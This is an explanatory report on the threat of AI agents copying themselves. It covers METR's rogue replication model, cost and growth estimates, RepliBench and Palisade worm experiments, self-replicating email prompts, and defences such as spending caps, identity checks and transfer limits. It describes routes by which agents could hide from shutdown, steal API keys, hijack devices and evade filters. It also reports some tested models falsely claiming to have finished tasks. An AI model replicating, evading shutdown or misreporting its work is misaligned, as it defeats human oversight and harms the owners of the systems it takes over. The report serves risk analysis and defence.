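### The rogue replication model

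METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began studying such agents in 2023. Pan and colleagues write that METR drew up 12 real-world tasks to test whether agents could obtain resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. The tasks did not require a model to steal its own weights.

In November 2024 METR set out a fuller account, the rogue replication threat model. It has five steps:

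1. A capable model's weights spread beyond its developer's control, through theft, a leak or open publication.
2. An agent using those weights starts running without any person in control of it.
3. The agent earns money, obtains computers and starts more copies, which do the same.
4. The copies spread out and hide, so that authorities can't shut them all down.
5. The population grows large enough to do serious harm.

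METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. One possible source of income was business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5% of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so cost alone would not stop them.

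Current rental prices allow a closer estimate of how large a population such an income could support. In 2024, US victims reported to the FBI about $2.8 billion in losses from this kind of fraud, and 5% of that is $140 million. The first two rows of the table use prices from May 2026 given in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The last row applies the same price per chip to a much larger model.

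| Model and hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per year | Servers that $140 million would rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 35 billion parameters, one A100 chip | $1–2 | $8,800–17,500 | 8,000–16,000 |
| 122 billion parameters, two H100 chips | $5–8 | $44,000–70,000 | 2,000–3,200 |
| Much larger model, 50 H100 chips | $125–200 | $1.1–1.8 million | 80–130 |

METR's lower figure of thousands therefore looks affordable with the smaller models. A million servers would cost at least $9 billion a year, far more than this fraud could pay for. However, one server can run several agents at once. Cost limits how many agents can run at any one time, but that limit keeps rising because the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of two to three each year.

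Critics of the model argue that a larger population of agents is also easier to find. Stopping agents from committing fraud is hard, but stopping them from renting thousands of servers should be easier, because relatively few companies rent out that much computing power. METR replied that the agents could avoid cloud companies by buying their own chips and spreading them over many hidden sites. But people would have to install and maintain the machines, and they might steal the chips or go to the police. Buying chips would also take far more money up front, which would slow growth.

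### What a rented copy has to earn

In the growth model, a self-funding population grows at the rate (v − c)/C − d, where v is a copy's hourly income, c is its hourly running cost, C is the price of setting up another copy and d is the removal rate. For example, a copy of the 122-billion-parameter model might earn $9 an hour and spend $300 setting up each successor, including the account, a deposit and failed attempts.

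| Rent per hour | Saved per hour | Doubling time if nobody removes copies | Average life needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $4 | 2.2 days | 3.1 days |
| $6.50 | $2.50 | 3.5 days | 5 days |
| $8 | $1 | 8.7 days | 12.5 days |
| $9 | nothing | no growth | no growth |

Ordinary differences in rental prices can determine whether an agent that barely covers its costs multiplies, but they have much less effect on an agent that earns well. If an agent earns $50 an hour, raising its hourly rent from $5 to $8 lengthens the doubling time only from 4.6 to 5 hours. To stop that population from growing, cloud companies would have to close its accounts within about seven hours on average.

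Failed attempts can raise C greatly if setting up a copy is a long task. An agent that fails at a constant rate and has an even chance of finishing a five-hour task would finish a 40-hour task about once in 256 tries. If failures become rarer as a task goes on, the odds would be closer to one in 20. Either way, this obstacle is shrinking quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a METR estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every four months. After eight months at that pace, an agent with a constant failure rate would finish the 40-hour task about once in four tries.

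In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario with supporting forecasts, the first rogue agents appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November. Starting from one agent, the population would have to double every nine days, which is slower than any of the growing populations in the table. With one A100 per agent, rent would reach $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day by November.

No population of self-replicating AI agents is known to exist. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October that AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own containment, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. This doesn't show that cost prevented an escape, because agents may have lacked the ability or the inclination, or nobody may have released an agent with enough money to start.

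### Tests of obtaining money and computers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models have the skills that METR's third step requires. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, covers four abilities: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. To limit the danger, AISI ran the tests in isolation and simulated many outside services.

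Models did well at buying computing power. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose servers of a suitable size and make cryptocurrency payments. One task was to open an Amazon cloud account, including simulated email and text-message checks. Models also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

Every model failed a simple identity check that required a fake identity card and a matching selfie. Several tried to draw the card from basic shapes. AISI concluded that agents would find it hard to use ordinary financial services without a human helper, but expected scores to rise substantially because better image generators had come out since the test. Like greylisting and Anubis, such a check relies on the software lacking a particular feature, in this case the ability to make convincing images.

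*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, reports that the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, it reached that level in nine groups. If the tries are independent, an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten means a success rate of only about 7% per try. A service that closed an account after one suspicious attempt would stop many agents that would get through if it allowed more attempts.

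The models may have been able to do some of the tasks they failed. A few identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks they had never started.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked scores on 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top five models still did best at obtaining computing power and money, and did worse at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. The combined score doesn't show whether newer models could pass the identity check.

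Real replication requires several such steps in a row. If each of the four abilities worked 60% of the time, an agent would complete all of them in about 13% of attempts, so it would need about eight attempts in its lifetime to replace itself. This estimate is rough at best because the tasks are simplified and the steps are unlikely to be independent. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world or would try to.

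### Copies made of text files

Some agents can copy themselves without copying a model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, relies on a hosted model for its reasoning. Its character and instructions are stored in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, and the rest of its software is free to download. To make a copy, the agent only has to put its text files on another server and start the program there. Some people who study AI risks call such agents "personality self-replicators".

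Agents that copy only their text files avoid a delay that would slow agents that also have to copy a model. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which would take more than nine days to upload over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second. The text files would take 0.04 seconds. Well-connected data centres can transfer a terabyte between them in under 15 minutes, so file size mainly hinders agents on ordinary internet connections.

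The people who raised this concern compared these agents to computer viruses, which are expensive and disruptive but don't threaten civilisation, and did not expect a catastrophe. They worried more about selection. An agent can edit its own instructions, and copies whose edits help them survive will become more common. Such a population might be easy to shut down early on and much harder later.

A hosting company can switch off an agent's server, the model provider can refuse the agent's requests, and payment companies can block its money. The model provider is best placed to stop it while only a few companies offer models good enough to run an agent for days. If the provider bans an account, every copy using that account stops at once, wherever the copies are.

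Critics expected little spread because leading models are expensive and the market for stolen or resold access may be too small to support many copies. They also argued that hosted models tend to ask permission before doing anything unusual and are trained to avoid harmful plans. One critic who ran an OpenClaw agent found that it often checked first, even before doing what its owner wanted. Another pointed out that agents could not get past common CAPTCHAs, though the best agents were much better at this by June 2026.

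The objections about cost and training apply mainly to hosted models. The critic with the OpenClaw agent expected the danger to grow once open-weight models matched the leading models of early 2026, perhaps in six to nine months. AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in 2025, so by that estimate open models have probably reached the early-2026 level. An agent that switches to an open model escapes the provider's ban, but it needs a server that can run the model. At the prices above, that server costs at least a dollar an hour, whereas the text-file agent alone can run on a very cheap or free one.

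Others disagreed about how easily a provider could recognise these agents. A phrase unique to one family's instructions would make every copy easy to find. But providers handle trillions of words and word fragments a day, and copies that changed their wording would be hard to tell from ordinary customers' agents. Somebody also suggested releasing defensive agents to hunt the harmful ones, like an immune system. The reply was that defensive agents would have to put effort into a useful job while the harmful ones put all of theirs into spreading, and that the defensive agents might also change in harmful ways.

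Delaying defences is risky because each copy that survives one outbreak could start the next. A few people thought some early, clumsy outbreaks might be useful as a warning, but that is a poor reason to delay.

### Prompts that spread between email assistants

A self-replicating prompt is a piece of text that makes a language model repeat it in its output, so it can pass from one AI assistant to the next without installing any software. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with a test worm called Morris II, which spread between AI email assistants in a laboratory. An infected assistant included the text in later replies and could also leak personal data or send spam.

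Each infected assistant uses its owner's account with the model provider, so a higher price per call costs the attacker nothing. A limit on messages can still work, because it reduces the number of new infections.

Suppose an assistant sends 20 replies a day without asking its user, one recipient in ten has a similar assistant, and half of those assistants become infected. Each infected assistant then infects one other a day. If the prompt stays active for ten days before someone removes it, the reproduction number is ten.

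| Automatic replies per day | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Few people would want an assistant that could answer only one email a day. A limit on new contacts, like the one in Williamson's email throttle, would interfere less but also protect less, because an assistant mostly writes to people its owner already knows. Requiring the owner to approve each reply would be stricter than any of these limits, provided the owner reads the replies.

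Milder limits could be enough against attacks that spread less easily, such as the one that passed between agents through shared artifacts. Its measured reproduction numbers ranged from 1.3 to 2.1. Bringing them down to one would take a 23% cut in successful transmissions at the low end and a 52% cut at the high end.

Filtering offers a better trade-off if it is accurate. With a reproduction number of ten, a filter on every assistant has to catch more than 90% of infected messages to stop the spread. Cohen and colleagues later built a filter that caught every infected message in their tests. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages, or about one every three days for someone whose assistant sends 20 messages a day. Attackers would surely look for wording that gets past it. But a model provider could run such a filter for all its customers, which would avoid the coverage problem that weakened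 the virus throttle.

### Usage tiers and spending caps

Model providers usually give new customers a low spending limit and raise it as the customers pay their bills. OpenAI's standard tiers in 2025 required both a payment and a wait. The last column shows how long each monthly limit would support an agent that makes 80 calls an hour at 20 cents each, or $16 an hour.

| Tier | Paid so far | Time since first payment | Monthly limit | Hours of agent work |
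|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | none | $100 | 6 |
| 2 | $50 | 7 days | $500 | 31 |
| 3 | $100 | 7 days | $1,000 | 63 |
| 4 | $250 | 14 days | $5,000 | 313 |
| 5 | $1,000 | 30 days | $200,000 | 12,500 |

At this price, an agent costs $11,520 to run for 30 days, so a single account can't support it continuously until the account reaches the fifth tier. The wait gives the provider time to look for suspicious accounts. If each suspicious account had a 5% chance of being found each day, only about one in five would last 30 days.

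The agent could instead open 115 accounts in the lowest tier. At 26 cents each, American phone verification codes would add only $30 to its monthly bill. Payment details are a bigger obstacle if the provider notices that many accounts share a card. How well usage tiers work therefore depends on how well the provider can link accounts belonging to the same customer. Tiers also restrain an agent less if it uses a cheap model. At two cents a call, the agent could run all month on 12 new accounts.

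An account's age is harder to fake than a phone number because even someone who quickly opens a hundred accounts has to wait for them to age, which makes old accounts worth stealing.

Customers can often set their own spending cap below the provider's limit. This protects a careless developer from a runaway agent, unless the agent controls the account and can raise the cap.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

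A cloud company usually knows less than a model provider about what its customers are doing. It can see how much computing a server uses and who pays for it, but it may not be able to tell one customer's AI model from another's. Checking customers' identities gives it another way to link accounts and keep out people it has banned.

An executive order of January 2021 told the US Commerce Department to write customer identification rules for cloud companies. The rules it proposed in January 2024 would have required companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. The reporting requirement rested on a second order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department still had not finalized the identification rules that year, which left identity checks mostly to each company's policy.

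Even if the rules had taken effect, they would have left gaps. They covered foreign customers, so an agent with a stolen American identity might have avoided them. A verified customer could also have started any number of copies of an agent. Identity checks limit the number of copies only if the provider also limits how much each person may rent.

When some sellers check customers less carefully than others, agents tend to end up renting from the least careful. Some small computing markets accept cryptocurrency and require little identification, but they offer far fewer chips than the large cloud companies. A market with 400 H100s could supply at most 200 of the two-chip servers in the example. Strict checks at the large companies would therefore limit how big a population of agents could get, even if they didn't prevent it from starting.

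Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that rules which raise the cost of obtaining a dangerous AI capability, including rules on cloud access, only delay access to it, because the underlying cost keeps falling. If that cost falls two- to threefold a year, a rule that doubles it delays access by eight to twelve months. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences against the harm itself, and choosing enforcement methods that don't become much more expensive as the number of people to watch grows.

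### Stolen keys

All these limits depend on the copy using its own account. A program normally identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, which works much like an npm publishing token. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the owner's expense, and the requests appear to come from a customer who has already passed every check.

Criminals were using stolen cloud accounts to reach hosted models well before agents could copy themselves. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described such an attack and estimated that one victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day, enough to run about 120 agents around the clock at $16 an hour each. For an agent using stolen access, the running cost c in the self-funding formula falls to zero, and a new copy takes only the effort of stealing another key. Raising the model's price then increases the victim's bill without affecting the thief.

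A spending cap still works, because it limits how much each stolen key is worth. Suppose a copy has to run for 20 hours to steal another working key. If each key has $500 left to spend, it pays for 31 hours, enough to steal about 1.6 more keys, and the population grows. If each has $100 left, it pays for only six hours, enough to steal about 0.3 more, and the population dies out. The population also dies out at any spending limit if victims or providers cancel stolen keys within ten hours on average, since each key then yields only 0.5 more.

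Sudden heavy use can reveal that a key has been stolen. A patient thief can make the theft harder to notice by spreading requests over many keys and keeping each one close to its normal level of use, but then gets less from each key. A hard cap limits use even if nobody notices the theft, but once the thief has used up the allowance, the owner's software stops too. Many businesses would rather risk a large bill than have their service fail, so the keys with the loosest caps are likely to belong to the customers with the most to steal.

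Who pays for the theft affects how quickly it ends. A provider that refunds the victim loses money every hour until it cancels the key, so it has a reason to find stolen keys quickly, whereas one that charges the victim in full earns money from the stolen use. However, refunds also make customers less careful about setting caps.

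## AI worms that run on stolen computers

An AI agent that steals API keys still depends on a provider to answer its requests. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, described a worm that needs no provider because it runs its own model on the computers it takes over. Each infection therefore costs the attacker nothing. They call providers' safeguards, including rate limits, "structurally irrelevant" to such a worm. If they are right, slowing it would require something other than prices or provider limits.

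### The Toronto experiment

The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100 chip. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable chip, it could install the model there. Copies on other machines sent their queries to a machine that had the model, so the worm could also spread to devices too weak to run the model.

In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one machine into a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days. Each of the 33 machines had at least one planted flaw, such as outdated software or a default password. None ran security software that could block an attack, and every machine could reach every other.

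| Step | Machines, on average | Share of all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a new copy | 20.4 | 62% |

(The paper gives the second share as 73.8% of the network, but that is 23.1 out of the 31.3 machines whose flaw the worm had identified.)

About 44% of the worm's attempts to break into machines succeeded. Most failures came from mistakes in the attack code, not from a poor choice of approach. Other copies of the worm kept trying the same machines, which made up for many of these failures. The average success rate per machine was a little over half, so with only one try at each machine the worm would have broken into about 18 instead of 23.

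Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm still gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information it looked up as it ran. Unlike Slammer, which a single patch could block, this worm could move on to another flaw.

### Why the worm grew in a straight line

The number of infected machines rose roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as the remaining targets were harder. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls that each target required.

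Linear growth is unusual for a worm, and the test setup probably explains part of it. To run all 15 experiments at once, the researchers ran the worm's reasoning on a shared pool of 30 chips, enough for about ten simultaneous requests per experiment. Each new copy had to share that fixed capacity with the earlier copies.

Guan and colleagues warn that the speeds may be too high, since a real worm might start with only one suitable chip. The pool could also have made later growth look too slow. In a network with many such chips, each one the worm captured would add computing power, so growth could become exponential.

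The researchers tested that step separately, using real chips and giving the worm administrator access from the start. The worm set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts, compared with 94% when the new copy relied on a model running elsewhere.

These figures give a rough estimate of how fast the worm could add machines that run its model. Five of the 33 machines (15%) counted as having a suitable chip. If the worm picks targets at random and sets up the model on 69% of the machines with such a chip, it has to take over about ten machines to gain one that can run the model. In the first five days, the pool supported about three new infections a day. A single A100 handled about a third as many requests as each experiment's share of the pool, so it might support one infection a day. At that rate, the worm would gain a second machine that can run the model after about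 ten days, or about 145 days if only 1% of machines had a suitable chip.

Defenders could therefore slow all the copies by finding the machines that run the model. Cleaning the others would matter less. If the machines running the model can support only three new infections a day, and defenders clean each of the other machines after two days on average, the number of those infected settles at about six. It doesn't fall to zero until somebody removes the machines running the model.

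Real networks also have fewer easy targets. If the worm could exploit only one machine in ten, and spent as long on each of the other nine, it would gain about one machine every three days instead of three a day.

### Copies that carry their own model

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes more than 1,000 test runs by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. In each run, an agent had to break into a server, install a model and its software there, and start it. The run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

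The Qwen models are open-weight and installed themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Agent | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
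| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |

The middle column is the better guide to what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model, because the attacker can train the model further to remove its refusals.

Palisade also tested whether a new copy could make another. Qwen3.6-27B received one instruction on a rented machine in Canada and then copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, with no further human help. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives an average of about 50 minutes per hop.

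If every copy continued at that pace and one attempt in three succeeded, the population would double in a little over two hours. The Toronto worm was far slower, mainly because its task was harder. Palisade told its agents which server to attack, and each server had one simple flaw, a suitable chip and login details stored where real systems rarely keep them. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly's criticism that these targets were easy.

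That criticism limits what the chain can show about spread on the open internet. Palisade's researchers expect the main obstacle to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right chips, and they didn't test that search. The chain does show that an agent can copy a model quickly once it has found such a server.

### How few attempts would be enough

If each copy is limited to five attempts, Qwen3.5-122B's 19% success rate gives an average of 0.95 new copies per copy, just under the one needed to sustain the population. A population that started with one copy would average about 20 copies in total, including the first, before it died out. At Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, even two attempts per copy give an average of 1.62 new copies, and the population would probably grow.

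This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that every generation is equally capable, and that new targets are as easy as the first. The measured rates are also uncertain. With nine successes in 47 runs, the true rate for Qwen3.5-122B could plausibly be from 10% to 33%, so five attempts could produce between 0.5 and 1.6 new copies on average.

The figure of 1.62 applies only to the first generation, because the copies that Claude Opus 4.6 made were copies of Qwen. Each Qwen copy, with two attempts at a 19% success rate, would average 0.38 successors. The line would average 2.6 copies in total and then end. If a model could install itself 81% of the time, the average number of copies would keep growing under the same cap.

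In a separate series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate also fell with each hop, to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At these rates, five attempts would produce an average of 0.44 new copies on the second hop and 0.32 on the third. The targets differed at each hop, so the decline doesn't prove that copies get worse with each generation.

A cap also works only if someone outside the infected machine counts the attempts. Sellke and colleagues proposed capping the number of addresses a machine contacts, but their limit of 10,000 would be far too loose here, because an agent that succeeds against one server in five could make about 2,000 copies before reaching it. A useful cap would have to count something rarer that every new copy needs.

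### A model spread over 15 TV boxes

Chips like the A100 are expensive, so their owners have good reason to monitor how heavily they are used. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, October 2026) tested whether a worm could use cheap household devices instead.

A version of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, ran on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box could hold the model, so each ran a small part of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). A token is a word or part of a word, so a page and a half of text would take about 43 minutes.

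A separate experiment tested spreading on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was installing a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than itself. So neither experiment showed a small model copying itself from one TV box to the next.

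Small models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to combine them. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Copies could also learn from earlier ones. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for their successors, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later. If setup were the only obstacle and each copy were capped at two attempts, it would produce an average of 0.9 new copies at first and up to 1.68 later. An outbreak that seemed to be dying out could then start to grow, so a cap based on the first generation's success rate might be too loose.

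Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, a version of Linux, objected that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents with instructions to spread and gave them targets that required no login. Zhou and Freeman accept that their results are an upper bound because the targets required no login, and they write that nobody yet has "a full rogue replicator".

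The missing login is somewhat realistic, because nearly all the TV boxes Synthient bought during its Kimwolf research had the same kind of weakness. A worm would still have to reach them inside people's home networks. Kurtzer's point about instructions is relevant to whether an AI would start copying itself unprompted, but it has little bearing on deliberate attacks, since a criminal would also launch the worm and tell it to spread.

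Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to double only every few days but to be hard to shut down because it has no central server. At three days per doubling, it would need about two months to grow from one TV box to two million, roughly Kimwolf's size. Defenders could stop that growth by removing infections after an average of 4.3 days, but nobody does this for these boxes in private homes.

Two million hijacked TV boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. According to 华尔街见闻, their combined output would equal that of about 40 H100 chips. Renting 40 H100s cost only $100 to $160 an hour in May 2026, so hijacking TV boxes is a poor way to save money on computing. The boxes appeal to an attacker mainly because no cloud company can switch them off.

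Stolen computers are also unreliable. If each computer is on 95% of the time, all 15 that a copy needs are on together only 46% of the time. A copy would need spare computers to run for long, which would reduce the number of copies.

### What theft does not make free

An attacker who runs a worm on stolen computers doesn't pay rent but does give up some income. They could, for example, sell computing time on a stolen A100 instead. The lost income may matter to an attacker who wants money, though not to one who wants to cause damage.

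The physical limits affect both kinds of attacker. If a copy makes one attempt at a time, the average time it needs to make another is roughly

T = w/(s·p) + F/B

where w is the number of tokens each attempt takes, s the number of tokens the copy produces per second, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, F the size of the weights and B the speed of the connection. None of these is a price.

The table assumes that an attempt takes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time. It compares the 15 TV boxes, on a slow home connection, with a server that produces 50 tokens a second. The connection speeds and the server's output are also assumptions. The size for the TV boxes assumes half a byte per parameter, and the size for the server is the amount of data Palisade's agents moved.

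| | 15 TV boxes | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 13 GB | 119 GB |
| Connection | 10 megabits a second | 100 megabits a second |
| Time to generate the text | 5.9 days | 1.1 hours |
| Time to copy the weights | 2.9 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Total | 6.1 days | 3.8 hours |

The TV boxes spend nearly all their time generating text, while the server spends most of its time copying weights. Making both connections ten times slower would lengthen the server's total to more than a day, but it would lengthen the TV boxes' total by a smaller proportion, to about seven days. Limiting transfers would therefore have the most effect on the worms that would otherwise spread fastest.

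Memory determines which machines can run the model at all. A worm can run a smaller model on cheaper devices, but smaller models make more mistakes. Saxton installed a model with one billion parameters on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One test can't establish what small models can do, but Zhou and Freeman also found that they had trouble completing long tasks.

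### Limits on large transfers

A critic in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that model weights are large and that moving them creates suspicious traffic. The weights in Palisade's tests took up 119 gigabytes, about 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Defenders could take advantage of this by limiting how much data a machine may send to a new destination.

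Suppose a company's network allows 10 gigabytes a day to each new destination unless somebody approves more. Palisade's paper cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. The last column applies that median to the transfer, assuming the chance of detection is the same each day.

| Model | Size of the weights | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time under the limit | Share still undetected at the end |
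|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 5 minutes | 10 hours | 97% |
| 26 billion parameters | 13 GB | 17 minutes | 1.3 days | 91% |
| 122 billion parameters | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 12 days | 44% |

The limit would lengthen each generation by 12 days and cut the reproduction number by more than half for the largest model, but it would barely slow the smallest one.

A cap on the number of large transfers would be stricter. If each machine could send only one set of weights before a person checked it, each copy could make at most one other. In Palisade's tests of Qwen3.6-27B, 27 runs got the weights onto the server and 16 of those produced a working copy, so the reproduction number under this cap would be about 0.6. Unlike the cap on attempts, this one would not need tightening as models improved, as long as it still detected their files.

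The limit would have to sit in the network equipment, out of the worm's reach. Guan and colleagues' own worm sometimes rewrote its code after a failed attempt, so they likewise placed every control for containing it outside the virtual machines.

Honest users also move large files, for backups, video and AI research. The network could exempt destinations that a machine uses regularly, as Williamson's throttle does, but AI laboratories would still need frequent approvals. They also own many of the chips that would be useful to a worm.

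A worm could avoid a limit on outgoing files by getting its weights elsewhere. In some of Palisade's runs, agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, without being told to. To stop this, the network would have to restrict large downloads too. Hugging Face could also limit downloads per address, but thousands of newly infected machines would each have their own address.

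Copies like those in the Toronto experiment that use a model on another machine don't have to move any weights, but they need a connection to that machine. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small sections that can't freely reach each other, which would cut many of these copies off from both the model and new targets.

### How long the physical limits will last

Better models need less memory for the same task. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well as the older Qwen3.5-122B with less than a quarter of the parameters. At the same number of bytes per parameter, its weights could be transferred under the 10-gigabyte limit in less than three days instead of 12. A threshold that catches today's capable models could miss their replacements within a year or so.

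A worm can also do more with the machines it already has when models improve without getting larger. Qwen3.5-35B gained administrator access in 36% of its runs, and the next version, with the same number of parameters, did so in 81%.

If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling two- to threefold a year, then in a year the TV boxes in the example will take two to three days, instead of six, to generate the text for each new copy. Faster devices would shorten this further, but people keep TV boxes for years, so the hardware in homes changes more slowly than the models. Limits on transfers would also become much less effective as model weights shrink, unless network operators kept lowering the threshold, which at some point would interfere with too much ordinary traffic.

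### Powerful exploits and smaller worms

All these limits apply to worms that carry a model or keep querying one. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine the different danger of people using AI to write ordinary worms. The report covers worms that destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

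Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main bottleneck for such worms is an "elite exploit", their term for a way to break into widely used software remotely and gain extensive control of the machine without any action by its user. Writing the rest of the worm is much easier. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploits behind WannaCry and NotPetya, and both attacks came within two months of those exploits being leaked to the public.

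The Toronto and Palisade experiments can't show whether this also holds for AI worms, because the researchers chose how hard it was to break in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of Palisade's simple target in every run but produced a working copy in only 6%, so copying was the harder step. In Toronto, the worm broke into 70% of the machines and copied itself to 88% of those, so breaking in was harder. The Toronto worm didn't need an elite exploit because it found a suitable flaw on each machine it broke into, but this took days on a network where every machine had such a flaw.

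A worm with an elite exploit would not need the time or the model, because AI would have done its work before the release. The worm could then be small enough to spread as fast as Slammer. Limits on large transfers would not affect it, but Williamson's throttle and filters on incoming traffic still could.

GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records on what would happen if AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the result is at best a rough guide. The median forecasts for when AI would reach that level were 2029 and 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was so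 much better at developing exploits.

Model providers have more influence over this kind of worm than over the one in Toronto. An attacker who needs a leading hosted model to develop the exploit has to get past the provider's safeguards, even if the finished worm never contacts a provider. The median respondent expected the risk to be lower with such safeguards than if the model's weights were released without them. The median respondent also expected a benefit from giving defenders access four months before the weights came out, though several respondents doubted that four months would be enough.
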